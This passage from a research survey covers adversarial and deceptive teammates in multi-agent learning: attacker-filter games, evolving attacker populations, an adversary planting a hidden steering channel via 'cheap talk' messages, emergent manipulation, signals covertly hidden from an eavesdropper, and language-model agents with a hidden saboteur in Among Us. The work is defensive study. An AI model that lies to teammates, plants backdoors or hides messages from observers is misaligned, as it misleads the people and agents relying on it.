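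The example also depends on the false message containing a trace of the honest one. If an adversarial teammate invented its whole report, the reconstructor would have little to recover, although the detector might still be useful.

### A game between attackers and filters

Xue and colleagues prepare for attackers that adapt by treating the contest as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the team loses. They use policy-space response oracles, a procedure that builds a collection of strategies for each side. It starts with a few attackers and a few filters, and measures the team's return for every pairing. It then finds the best random mixture of each side's strategies, trains a new attacker against the mixture of filters and a new filter against the mixture of attackers, and adds both to the collections. It repeats these steps until neither side can find a better reply or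 it reaches a set limit.

Suppose the team's returns are as follows.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 40 | 28 |
| Filter 2 | 30 | 40 |

Filter 1 alone guarantees a return of 28, and filter 2 alone guarantees 30. If the team uses filter 1 with probability 5/11 and filter 2 otherwise, its expected return is about 34.5 against either attacker. This works only if the attacker cannot tell which filter the team is using. The next attacker trains against this mixture, so it has to find a weakness that the two filters share or that switching between them does not cover.

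The mixture of filters earned a higher expected return than a single filter in all six comparisons with one attacker. The gains were 2.5% and 10.9% in the predator task and 9.2% and 8.4% in two StarCraft battles. With two attackers in slightly larger teams, the gains were 2.3% and 8.0%, and the margins of error overlap for the smaller gain. These improvements are modest, and Xue and colleagues do not say that they were measured against a new attacker trained on the finished mixture, which is the test that revealed the single filter's weakness. The main results do not include a score for a filtered team whose senders are all honest, so it is unknown how much false alarms reduce the return.

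### An evolving population of attackers

*Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents MA3C, a method that trains the agents themselves against attackers that can alter any message.

A team of $N$ agents has $N(N-1)$ one-way channels between agents, which is a lot for one attacker to control. MA3C therefore divides each attacker into $N$ parts. Each part receives one agent's observations and alters that agent's outgoing messages, up to a fixed limit. All the parts share a reward equal to the negative of the team's, so attacking becomes a cooperative task.

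To avoid overfitting, MA3C keeps a population of 20 attackers. In each round, it trains a quarter of them further against the current team, then compares each new attacker with the most similar existing one. It measures similarity by how the team behaves under each attack, since different distortions may cause the same mistake. If the two attackers differ enough, the new one replaces the oldest in the population. Otherwise, MA3C keeps whichever of the two does more harm. The team then trains again, with a randomly chosen attacker in each episode.

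The table shows the share of episodes in which the team succeeded. In the corridor task, the agents must reach a target at the same moment. In the StarCraft battle, a scout must lead two soldiers to four enemies. In the gold task, one of three agents starts near the gold, and all three must gather to load it. Yuan and colleagues trained the 20 new attackers separately for the test.

| Training | Corridors: no attack | Corridors: new attackers | StarCraft: no attack | StarCraft: new attackers | Gold: no attack | Gold: new attackers |
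|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Random noise | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| One attacker and its earlier versions | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Population without the diversity rule | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| MA3C | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| AME | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

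Training against one kind of disturbance did not transfer well to another. In the corridor task, the team trained with random noise succeeded every time when tested with random noise, but 13% of the time against the new attackers. MA3C did best against the new attackers in all three tasks, though in the gold task training against a single attacker and its earlier versions worked just as well.

These attackers were new to the team, but Yuan and colleagues produced them with the same method and the same limit on distortion as the training population, which favours MA3C. It is also unclear which team the attackers were trained against, so the results may not apply to an attacker that has adapted to the finished team. When Yuan and colleagues allowed larger distortions, every method did worse, although MA3C kept its lead in the StarCraft battle.

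Without an attack, MA3C's success rate averaged only one percentage point below that of ordinary training across the study's six tasks. Two of the simpler forms of adversarial training were less reliable in the corridors, where they succeeded about two thirds of the time without an attack and more often with one. Spreads of almost 0.5 between training runs suggest that some runs learned the task and others failed completely, so the difference may be due to chance. If these two methods trained with an attacker in every episode, as MA3C does, the agents may also have been unfamiliar with honest messages. EIR-MAPPO's training guards against this by leaving the adversary out of half the episodes.

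The MA3C teams probably learned to read distorted observations correctly, perhaps by comparing the messages with one another or with their own observations. Ignoring one sender would not have been enough, because any channel could come under attack. The agents also had little room to invent a new code, because in these tasks they broadcast their observations directly. Distrusting all messages doesn't fit the gold task, where two of the agents need to hear where the gold is.

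AME's weakness is clearer in the gold task, where it succeeded only 23% of the time without any attack, and never in a version with nine regions instead of four. Yuan and colleagues suggest that AME's small groups of messages leave out the one that matters. The test is hard for AME because each agent has two teammates and so receives only two messages, too few for AME's guarantee to cover even one false message.

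MA3C's main drawback is its long training time. In the gold task, training took just over five days, compared with about nine hours for ordinary training and 30 hours with a single attacker. A population of five attackers seemed to work about as well as one of 20 in that task, so some of that time may be avoidable.

### Choosing the other trainees

The agents that learn alongside the adversary also affect what a team learns. Kretchmer and Crandall, in *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, varied these partners while keeping the adversaries the same. Each of their agents tries to raise its own score and learns through simulated evolution instead of reinforcement learning, so the results apply only indirectly to a team with a common reward.

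In the game, ten players each start with a popularity of 100. In each round, a player can keep its tokens for protection, give them to others to make them more popular, or use them to steal popularity. Tokens from popular players have a larger effect. Two players are adversaries called CATs, which keep all their tokens in the first round and then jointly attack the weakest of the other players. If the other eight fail to coordinate, the CATs can eliminate them one at a time.

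Earlier agents of this kind learned either to cooperate or to protect themselves. Those that evolved without CATs cooperated well, but CATs usually reduced their popularity to zero. Those that evolved with CATs nearly always defeated them by keeping about 90% of their tokens, but their own average popularity fell to 72. Giving so little to everyone is similar to discounting everyone's messages.

Kretchmer and Crandall put two CATs in every training game and compared three kinds of partner: random members of the evolving population, exact copies of the agent, and an equal mixture of the two. Some agents could also chat to propose groups, announce how they would use their tokens, accuse others or express fear. A trust score rose when a player kept its word and fell when the player broke it. The table shows results for agents without a separate fear mechanism, which had no significant effect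 on its own.

| Training partners | Chat | Popularity, with CATs | Tokens kept, with CATs | Popularity, no CATs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 81.5 | 81% | 122.8 |
| Random | Yes | 85.0 | 80% | 119.1 |
| Copies | No | 149.0 | 44% | 282.9 |
| Copies | Yes | 180.9 | 34% | 265.1 |
| Mixture | No | 136.3 | 48% | 239.5 |
| Mixture | Yes | 153.3 | 45% | 225.6 |

Without chat, training with copies rather than random partners raised final popularity by 67.5 points. Chat added 31.9 points for agents that had trained with copies and 3.5 for those that had trained with random partners, so the choice of training partners mattered more than chat. All six groups reduced between 93% and 99% of the CATs to almost nothing. The agents that trained with copies were no better at this, but they gave up much less cooperation.

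A likely reason is that copies share the benefits of a joint defence. In a random population, an agent that spends tokens on fighting the CATs also protects agents that spend nothing, and evolution favours those that spend nothing. Among copies, every agent contributes the same amount. A common reward already removes much of this problem, so a team that has one might gain less from choosing its training partners this way.

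The study is also weak evidence about false messages, because CATs follow a fixed rule for using tokens, and the description of that rule includes no chat. The messages helped honest players coordinate, but nobody tested them against a skilled liar. Practice with CATs also did not prepare the agents for every threat. In some games with agents modelled on human players, a few of those agents became powerful and then eliminated the others, and evolved agents without chat often could not stop them.

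### Interference from a useless channel

In all these experiments, the designer chose the adversaries to give the agents useful practice, but a real adversary present during training might try to stop the team from learning. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) studies an extreme case, with a single learning agent that sees the whole state $s$ of its environment. An adversary adds a message $m = f(s)$ to each observation. The message gives the agent no new information and does not change the reward function or the environment's dynamics. The adversary cannot see the agent's actions or network, and it must use the same rule $f$ throughout the agent's training.

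Lu and colleagues prove that the messages have no effect on an agent that stores a separate table entry for each combination of state and message, as long as its initial entries do not favour any message. Each state always comes with the same message, so adding the message only relabels the state. They also prove that any learning method guaranteed to reach the best policy still reaches it, though the adversary may slow the learning.

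A neural network has no such protection, because it uses the same weights in many states. Suppose an agent estimates the value of one action in two states, with one weight for each state and a third for the message. If the message is 3 in both states, the network's inputs are $(1,0,3)$ and $(0,1,3)$. A standard update changes each weight in proportion to its input, so an update that raises the estimate in the first state by 10 units also raises it in the second by 9. Without the message, the second estimate would not change. If the action is good in the first state and bad in the second, learning about one state undoes most of what the agent has learned about the other. The agent can eventually get both right by using the first two weights, but it takes longer. If the messages were 3 and −3, raising one estimate would lower the other, which would speed up learning.

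Lu and colleagues found both effects. They trained the adversary by trying many variations of $f$, training new agents with each one and favouring the variations that made the agents learn worst. In four simple control tasks and games, agents learned much worse with the adversary's messages than with random messages or all zeros. In a pole-balancing task, updates from early in an episode conflicted with updates from later in the episode. When Lu and colleagues rewarded the sender for helping, the updates reinforced one another and the agents learned faster.

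The adversary could also plant a way to control the agent later. In one task, an agent learned to move a robot arm to a blue circle while the adversary's messages trained it to respond to the channel. After training, new messages steered the arm to a different target that the adversary chose. The messages worked almost as well as a controller trained directly for that target, although the sender had never trained with that agent.

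An adversary that learned during the agent's training did less damage than one that had prepared in advance for the whole course of that training. The learning adversary had more freedom, since it could change its messages as it went and train directly against the agent. But it aimed only to exploit the agent's current policy, and the agent eventually learned to ignore it. Preparing the more damaging adversary took over eight million practice agents in the pole-balancing task. An adversary that joined one team's re-adaptation would find it hard to prepare as thoroughly unless it could simulate the team.

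Lu and colleagues recommend removing inputs that an outsider might control. A team that depends on its messages cannot remove them. Its agents also see only part of the state, so they could suffer from interference and false information at the same time.

### A test of what knowledge adds

Most of these experiments change the agents' training but not what the agents are told about adversaries. A clean test of how knowing about an adversary affects a team would vary the two separately. Some teams would train with an adversary in half of their episodes, and others would train with none. Within each group, researchers would tell a third of the teams nothing about adversaries, a third whether one is present, and a third which teammate it is. They would then test each of the six kinds of team with and without an adversary, giving twelve results.

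The next table uses the eight-box game, where each of three senders reports one digit of the prize's number, to give a rough idea of what to expect. It shows the win rates of ideal listeners that know only what their training could teach them. The last column lists studies of similar teams.

| Trained with adversaries | Agents told | Win rate with an adversary | Win rate without one | Closest studies |
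|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing | 0 | 1 | Blumenkamp and Prorok; Kazari and Dán; Yuan and colleagues |
| No | One is present | 0 | 1 | – |
| No | Which it is | 0 | 1 | – |
| Yes | Nothing | 0 | 1 | Li and colleagues; Kazari and Dán; Xue and colleagues; Yuan and colleagues |
| Yes | One is present | 1/4 | 1 | Aitchison and colleagues, with an adversary only |
| Yes | Which it is | 1/2 | 1 | Li and colleagues; Kazari and Dán |

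The first three rows are the same because a team that never trained with an adversary has not learned to use a warning. A real network might respond unpredictably to the unfamiliar input. Researchers could add a version with a fixed rule, such as deleting the named sender's messages, to separate the value of the information from the team's ability to use it.

In the fourth row, a listener that trained with adversaries still believes every report, because adversaries appear in only half of its episodes and it cannot recognise them in a single round. In a longer task, its memory would help it recognise them, so all six kinds of team should have the same memory, unlike those in Kazari and Dán's comparison.

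The studies cover the first and fourth rows fairly well, although Yuan and colleagues studied tampering. Blumenkamp and Prorok also did not report how their re-adapted teams performed when everyone was honest. Aitchison and colleagues' hidden-role game always includes an adversary, so it has no results for teams without one. The studies in the last row concern harmful actions, not false messages. None of these studies compares all three knowledge conditions in one communicating team.

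As in Li and colleagues' tests, researchers should train a new adversary against each frozen team, in every position on the team. They also need to use the same rule for every team when choosing which version to keep. Li and colleagues kept versions that had become more robust without losing reward in ordinary cooperation, which helps explain why their teams still performed well without an adversary. A study that kept the most robust version regardless of that reward might find a larger drop in performance without an adversary.

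A further test would give some teams a wrong label. In the eight-box game, a listener that trusts the adversary and distrusts an honest sender loses whenever the adversary lies. The label must therefore be right more than half of the time for naming the adversary to be better than announcing only that one is present. If all three senders are honest, a false accusation cuts the listener's win rate from 1 to 1/2.

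## When the agents invent the signals themselves

In the eight-box game, everyone agrees beforehand that a report of 1 means the digit is 1, so a false report is easy to define. Agents that learn their own protocol have no such agreement, so a signal's meaning depends on how senders have used it and how receivers have learned to respond. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) point out in *Emergent Communication under Competition* that such a protocol has meaning only for the agents that learned it together.

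If a sender starts using a signal differently, it may be lying, or it may just have switched to a new code. One test is to compare the message with how honest senders used the signal before, as Blumenkamp and Prorok's decoder in effect did. Another is to check whether the receiver would have done better without the message. These tests can give different results. When a sender and its listener change their code together, their messages no longer match past usage, but nobody is misled. Messages can also match past usage and still mislead, if the sender keeps the old code after everyone else has changed.

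### A sender that swaps two symbols

Suppose a beacon is in the left or the right room, with equal probability. A sender sees which room it is in and sends the symbol A or B to a listener, which then goes to one of the rooms. During training the two settled on A for left and B for right, but now the sender swaps the symbols.

A frozen listener goes to the wrong room every time, so its success rate falls from 1 to 0, below the one half it would get by guessing.

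A listener that keeps learning can recover. Suppose it stores a number $w$ for each symbol, which estimates how often the symbol's old meaning is correct. Each $w$ starts at 1. After each search, the listener moves the received symbol's $w$ a tenth of the way towards 1 if the old meaning was correct and towards 0 if it was wrong. It follows the old meaning as long as $w$ is above one half. After $n$ searches with a swapped symbol, $w = 0.9^n$, which is 0.53 after six searches and 0.48 after seven. The listener therefore fails seven times with each symbol and then succeeds every time. By then it takes A to mean "right", so it would be odd to still call the message a lie.

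Rita, Tallec and colleagues, in *Emergent Communication*, split the loss in such a game into two parts, which makes the difference precise:

$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{H(X \mid M)}_{\text{information loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(X \mid M)\,\|\,L(X \mid M)\big)\big]}_{\text{co-adaptation loss}}$$

Here $X$ is the beacon's location, $M$ is the message, $P$ is the true probability of each location given the message, and $L$ is the listener's estimate of that probability. The information loss is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal listener. The co-adaptation loss (a Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL) is the extra loss from a listener that misreads the code. If the listener is 95% sure of the old meanings, the swap raises its loss from 0.07 to 4.32 bits, all of it co-adaptation loss. If the sender instead chose its symbols at random, the information loss would be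 1 bit, and the listener could not reduce it by learning.

A real adversary has no reason to stop after one swap. If it knows $w$, it can return to the old code as soon as the listener has switched to the new one. The resulting error raises $w$ from 0.48 to 0.53, so the listener goes back to the old meaning. The adversary then swaps again, and the listener is wrong every time. As in the two-door game with a likely adversary, the listener can't guarantee doing better than guessing, so the result is babbling. Continued learning protects a team from a sender that changes its code once, but not from one that keeps changing it in response to the listener.

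Training with noise does not help much against an adversary either. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) found that agents trained over a noisy channel add redundancy to their messages. For example, a sender might repeat each symbol three times. If noise independently flips each symbol 10% of the time, a majority vote over the three is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but an adversary can send the wrong symbol all three times.

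### Signalling, listening and manipulation

Researchers need a way to tell whether invented signals do anything. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish two conditions. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows *positive listening* if the messages it receives change its behaviour, which they test by comparing how it acts after the actual message and after a message of all zeros.

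One measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

It is zero if the message carries no information about the action. To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication. This applies the same formula to the message and the other agent's action, but the researcher changes the message while holding the rest of the situation fixed.

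Their experiments show why a study needs both. In each round, two agents exchanged symbols and then chose actions, and a new table of rewards determined what each earned. The agents' interests overlapped only partly. In the smallest version of the game, speaker consistency was 0.202, which suggested that the messages were meaningful. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents while replacing every message with a random one before it arrived. Speaker consistency was still 0.198, even though nothing an agent sent could have had any effect.

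This happened because each agent's network used the same layers to produce both the action and the message. Once those layers had learned to sort situations by the best action, the agent's messages differed between those situations too. When Lowe and colleagues gave each agent a separate network for messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.028. In the original teams, whose agents used shared layers, changing a message made almost no difference to the other agent's action in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

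A researcher who decodes an adversary's message and finds it false therefore still has to show that another agent acted on it. Even measuring both signalling and listening is not enough to tell whether the message helped, as the table shows for the two-room example with a frozen listener. Signalling is the mutual information between the symbol and the beacon's location. Listening is the mutual information between the symbol and the listener's choice when a researcher picks each symbol half the time.

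| Sender | Signalling | Listening | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the original code | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| Swaps the symbols | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Picks symbols at random | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1/2 |

Honest and swapped messages get the same scores because neither measure depends on reward. A high listening score means that the sender influences the listener, and the sender could use that influence to help or to harm.

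### How far interests must overlap

Noukhovitch and colleagues studied how much conflict a learned protocol can survive. In their game, a sender and a receiver each have a target on a circle, and the targets are $b$ degrees apart. Only the sender sees its target. It sends one symbol, the receiver picks a point $a$, and each agent loses the angle between that point and its own target $T_i$:

$$L_i = \min\big(|T_i - a|,\ 360^\circ - |T_i - a|\big).$$

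At $b = 0°$ the agents have the same goal. At $b = 180°$ their losses always add up to 180°, so one agent can reduce its loss only by increasing the other's. If the receiver learns nothing from the message, it guesses, and each agent's loss averages 90°. Any total below 180° is therefore evidence that the message conveyed information.

The agents learned to communicate without any special reward for it. They conveyed less information the farther apart their targets were, and a negligible amount at 120°. These are the best results from 100 training configurations at each level of conflict, averaged over five runs, so although agents can learn to communicate under conflict, the results don't establish that they usually will.

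A rough calculation suggests why communication breaks down around there. Once the receiver can read the messages, it can go straight to its own target, which leaves the sender with a loss of $b$ degrees. This is better for the sender than a guess only if $b$ is below 90°. Above 90°, the sender gains by making its messages uninformative so that the receiver has to guess.

In a second version, the messages were real numbers instead of symbols. Judged by total loss, the agents communicated better than before. But at 120° and 150°, the receiver came close to its own target while the sender did worse than it would have without a channel. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation, and reserve "communication" for cases where both sides benefit. Total loss can't distinguish the two, because at 120°, losses of 0° and 120° add up to the same total as two losses of 60°. The researchers suggest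 choosing between training runs by the sum of the squared losses, which is 14,400 in the first case and 7,200 in the second.

Here the receiver exploited the sender, but the same test applies when an adversarial teammate exploits the receiver. The listener in the two-room example succeeds less often with swapped symbols than with no messages, so it is being manipulated. It is hard to know, though, how the agents would have done without messages. Lowe and colleagues warn that a trained network may fail when a researcher blanks out its messages just because it was never trained on blank ones, even if the messages were useless.

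Noukhovitch and colleagues also re-examined an earlier negative result. In 2018, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues had two agents negotiate over a pool of items, and found that agents with separate rewards did not learn to use a message channel effectively. They suggested that the game was too competitive, or that agents needed to play it repeatedly. When Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the game, one agent took nearly everything even without messages. They then replaced the invented language with a choice of which parts of a proposal to reveal. The losing agent revealed its proposals, but the dominant one hid them, having learned that not communicating was in its interest. After they changed the rule for ending the game, neither agent could dominate without communicating, and both earned more when they communicated.

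This explanation fits Noukhovitch and colleagues' version of the game better than the original. Cao and colleagues reported a fairly even split when the agents could send messages, but Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce that result, even with help from Cao's team.

A teammate rewarded for the team's failure is in the same position as the sender at 180°, so it has no reason to help build a protocol. In a larger team, though, the honest members can build one among themselves, and the adversary can learn it by listening.

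### Invented signals in Werewolf

*RLupus* (Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi, 2021) lets agents invent signals in Werewolf, a game in which the villagers vote each day to execute a player and the wolves kill a villager each night. The wolves know everyone's role. A villager knows only its own role and the number of wolves, so it knows that adversaries are present but not who they are. The villagers were trained with reinforcement learning, and the wolves followed fixed rules.

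Before voting, each player could broadcast a signal of a fixed number of symbols. Brandizzi and colleagues varied this number and the number of values each symbol could take. The table shows how often the villagers won when the wolves voted at random. "Many values" means as many values as players.

| Signal | 9 players | 21 players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 42% |
| One symbol, two values | 19% | 25% |
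| One symbol, many values | 21% | 72% |
| Nine symbols, two values | 45% | 98% |
| 21 symbols, two values | – | 94% |
| One symbol per player, many values | 19% | 61% |

Villagers who acted at random would win about 3% of the nine-player games and 12% of the larger ones. Most kinds of signal helped a good deal. In a game with 14 villagers and two wolves, the villagers won 90% of games without signals and 98% with a single two-valued symbol.

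Brandizzi and colleagues conclude that two-valued symbols work better than a larger vocabulary, and speculate that this is because the game has two roles. The table supports their conclusion only for long signals. With a single symbol, the larger vocabulary made hardly any difference in the small game and did far better in the large one. A larger vocabulary gives the agents more possible codes to search through, so long signals with many values may have been harder to learn. The villagers in the large game did worse with one two-valued symbol than with none, which Brandizzi and colleagues attribute to poor exploration in training. They do not report how much results varied between training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

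The villagers' win rate also depended on how the wolves behaved. With a single two-valued symbol in the nine-player game, the villagers won 19% of the time against wolves that voted at random and 8% against wolves that all voted for the same player. They won 40% of the time against wolves that sometimes took revenge on villagers who had voted for them, because the revenge revealed which players were wolves.

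But the wolves' rules only cover whom to target, not how to send misleading signals. If the wolves' signals did not follow the villagers' code, the villagers could even have used the difference to recognise the wolves. A wolf that learned the code could remove this clue and use the code to accuse a villager. Brandizzi and colleagues left out wolves that learn because they would have made it harder to study how the villagers' language emerged. The results are good evidence that honest agents can develop useful signals with adversaries around, but they don't show that the signals would stay useful against an adversary that learns to use them.

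### Votes as the only channel

The adversary learns in *Hidden Agenda*, a game described by Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022). Four Crewmates collect fuel for their ship while one Impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. The Impostor knows everyone's role, but the Crewmates don't know who the Impostor is. A vote starts when a Crewmate outside the beam's range sees somebody use it, or after 200 steps without a vote. Voting lasts 25 steps, during which players can change their votes and see how everyone voted a step earlier. Only the final votes decide who goes to jail, so players can use earlier votes as signals. They have no other explicit way to communicate.

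During training, the agents also had help that they did not have when they played afterwards. The network that estimated the value of each situation received the players' true roles, and each agent had to predict those roles from its own memory.

In three of ten training runs, the Crewmates won mainly by voting out the Impostor. In two they won mainly by collecting fuel, and in the other five the Impostor won by freezing them. When the Crewmates trained without the extra help, the Impostor won by freezing them in all ten runs, so they needed labels for the adversary while they learned, though not afterwards. Each agent also kept the same role and co-players throughout training, so the Crewmates may have learned the habits of one particular Impostor.

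In a run where the Crewmates won by collecting fuel, they formed two pairs. Although they could not talk, the members of each pair stayed close together and tended to end up voting the same way. Kopparapu and colleagues see this as the kind of partnering human players do in similar games, where two people work side by side so that each can accuse the Impostor if it attacks the other.

It is less clear that the partners were communicating. Two agents that stay together see the same events, so they might vote alike even if each ignored the other's votes. A researcher could test this by changing one partner's early votes and measuring the other's positive listening. In one episode that Kopparapu and colleagues describe, a Crewmate that the Impostor had tried to freeze voted against it at almost every step, and another Crewmate eventually joined in. This looks like persuasion, but it is one example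 that they interpreted after the fact. Earlier in the episode, the group had voted to jail an innocent Crewmate.

### Hiding a signal from an eavesdropper

In *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*, Yu, Mu and Goodman (2022) trained a speaker to describe an object to a listener while an adversary received the same messages. The pair had to understand each other without letting the adversary work out what they meant. They learned covert signals when they had either extra training time or shared knowledge about the adversary. The resulting languages had fewer distinct messages, and each message tended to have several meanings.

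This adversary, however, is an eavesdropper rather than a teammate, and it sends no messages that the listener might believe. The team therefore has to keep its messages secret, whereas with an adversarial teammate it would have to judge whether messages are honest.

In a covert communication task in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020), the speaker and listener both observe a key that changes every episode, but the eavesdropping adversary does not. Suppose the key is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The speaker sends A for the left room and B for the right when the key is 0, and does the reverse when it is 1. The listener always understands the symbol, but to the eavesdropper it is equally likely to mean either room. An adversarial teammate would also have the key, so it could read every message and send false ones in the same code. If the honest agents had a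 key that this teammate lacked, they would already have a way to tell it apart from the others.

So this study does not show that knowing about an adversarial teammate would help agents invent signals that are safe from it. Messages with several meanings might even make such a teammate harder to catch, because it could claim to have meant something else.

### Forming a protocol with an adversary present

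An adversary that is there from the first step could in principle stop a protocol from forming. Go back to the two rooms, but let the sender and listener start with no code. An honest sender uses A for left and B for right with probability $(1+s)/2$, and the listener follows this code with probability $(1+r)/2$. At $s = r = 0$ both act at random. In each episode the sender is an adversary with probability $q$, and it reverses whatever code the honest sender currently uses. The listener does not know which kind of sender it has. Its success rate is

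$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{(1-2q)\,sr}{2}.$$

If both start exactly at zero, they stay in babbling. If they start with a slight lean in the same direction, each has a reason to strengthen it, because a larger $s$ makes it worthwhile to increase $r$ and vice versa. When both learn by following the gradient and the honest sender learns only in its own episodes, the code grows at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{(1-q)(1-2q)}$. That is 85% of the adversary-free rate at $q = 0.1$, 53% at $q = 0.3$ and 23% at $q = 0.45$. When $q$ is above one half, the listener learns to do the opposite of the code, the honest sender changes its code to match, and both keep changing without settling.

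In this simple game, a protocol can therefore form despite an adversary, but it takes longer and most senders must be honest. The example is pessimistic in one respect, since a real adversary would also have to learn the emerging code before reversing it.

Distrust can do more damage than the adversary by slowing or preventing the formation of a code. If a defence multiplies the effect of every message by a trust weight $\tau$, the code takes $1/\tau$ times as long to form. At $\tau = 0.1$ that is ten times as long, and at $\tau = 0$ the team never leaves babbling. A trust score based on accuracy has a similar problem early in training, when an honest sender's messages are no more predictive than an adversary's.

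A designer can avoid this by letting honest agents develop a protocol before introducing adversaries, as Blumenkamp and Prorok did, or by leaving the adversary out of some episodes, as in EIR-MAPPO. I expect either approach to be safer than starting with suspicious agents.

The studies so far do not show whether a team can invent useful signals while an adversary learns alongside it. The villagers in *RLupus* formed useful signals with wolves present throughout, but those wolves did not learn. The Impostor in *Hidden Agenda* learned from the start, but the players could only vote. A fuller test would give a team a free channel and an adversary that learns to signal from the first step, then compare it with the same team without an adversary. The comparison is needed because a team's failure to develop a protocol is, on its own, weak evidence that an adversary prevented it. The agents that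 Lowe and colleagues trained never learned to communicate when the table of rewards stayed the same from round to round, even when their interests partly overlapped.

### Messages with a fixed meaning

A designer can avoid much of this trouble by setting the signals and their meanings in advance. Starting with agents that can use a human language is not enough, because they may drift away from it. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on images and text also develop their own protocols, which the models often interpret better than people do.

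Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, build every message from a fixed dictionary. Each object, attribute and value has its own long list of numbers, called a hypervector. The sender combines them as

$$\text{message} = \sum_{e} \text{id}_e \otimes \Big(\sum_{k} \text{attribute}_k \otimes \text{value}_{e,k}\Big),$$

where $e$ runs over the objects it observes, $k$ runs over their attributes, and $\otimes$ is an operation that binds two hypervectors into one. A receiver can undo the binding to look up a particular fact. In a simple version, $\otimes$ multiplies the lists number by number. If "position" is $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and "room 5" is $(1,-1,1,-1)$, the bound message is $(1,-1,-1,1)$. Multiplying it by "position" again gives back "room 5". Song and colleagues use a more elaborate operation and lists of up to 256 numbers, and the receiver picks the dictionary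 entry closest to the result. A separate part of the message records the sender's last few actions in the same way.

The messages were robust to some kinds of interference. In one corridor task, the strongest single-step attack reduced the team's success rate only from 100% to 92.7%, while a defence with learned messages fell from 99.3% to zero. But in a StarCraft battle, the same attack reduced the new method's success rate from 79% to 25%. All of these attacks tampered with messages in transit, and Song and colleagues did not test a teammate that lies.

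A fixed dictionary would still help against an adversarial teammate, mainly because it makes it possible to define a lie. A sender that swaps two entries has broken the code and can't claim to be using a new one. If the message places a beacon in room 5, a receiver that has searched room 5 can check the claim directly. Piazza and Behzadan's conduct test needs readable observations from the sender, which these messages would supply. Mitchell and colleagues' filter would also not need retraining whenever the team changed its code. These are reasons to try combining the methods, but nobody has yet reported doing so.

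The remedy has drawbacks too. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding is separate from the training of the policy, and that agents don't decide what to communicate. A team that learns its own code can leave out whatever doesn't matter for the task, but these agents send whatever the designer's format includes. An adversary that knows the encoding can also send a readable but false message, such as a report of a beacon in an empty room that no other agent has visited. The encoding will protect that report from noise as well as it protects an honest one.

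## Language-model teams with a hidden saboteur

Song and colleagues gave their agents a dictionary that fixed the meaning of every message. Agents built on large language models start with a much larger vocabulary, learned from huge amounts of text. They can use and interpret a sentence such as "Green was in the room with the body" before playing any games. If a teammate sends that sentence when Green was elsewhere, it is lying, and any player who was in that room at the time can detect the lie.

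Agents can also judge a claim by who made it. The Werewolf players in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) sorted statements by how reliable each speaker seemed.

A designer can also use the prompt to warn language-model agents that an adversary may be present. The agents in earlier sections needed a special input for such a warning and practice in using it, but a language model can respond to the prompt without further training. Its trust in a teammate can therefore come from the prompt or from training on the task, which changes the model's weights. Only experiments that train the agents can show what reinforcement learning contributes.

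### Separate rewards for listening and speaking

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play a simplified version of the hidden-role game Among Us. Four crewmates and one impostor move between rooms. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting the impostor out, and the impostor wins by killing crewmates until only one is left. Players see everyone in their own room, except that a crewmate working on a task sees nothing. When somebody reports a body, each survivor speaks twice and then votes. The crewmates know that an impostor is present but not who it is.

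Winning or losing is a poor training signal for communication, because a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose when the others vote for someone else. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two more signals, one for interpreting messages and one for sending them.

For listening, the game asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for, before the discussion and again after each message. The answers don't affect the game, but they show how much probability the crewmate assigns to each player. Training then reduces the loss

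$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\log \pi^i(q \mid \tau^i),$$

where $q$ is a vote for the true impostor and $\tau^i$ is everything crewmate $i$ has observed and heard. If the crewmate gives the impostor a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At 0.8 it is only 0.22. As with the belief network of Li and colleagues, training uses the adversary's true identity, but the agents have to manage without it when they play.

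There is no correct answer for what to say, so the speaking signal depends on how the message changes other crewmates' beliefs. If $B$ is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true impostor, a speaker earns

$$r_{\text{speak}} = B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}.$$

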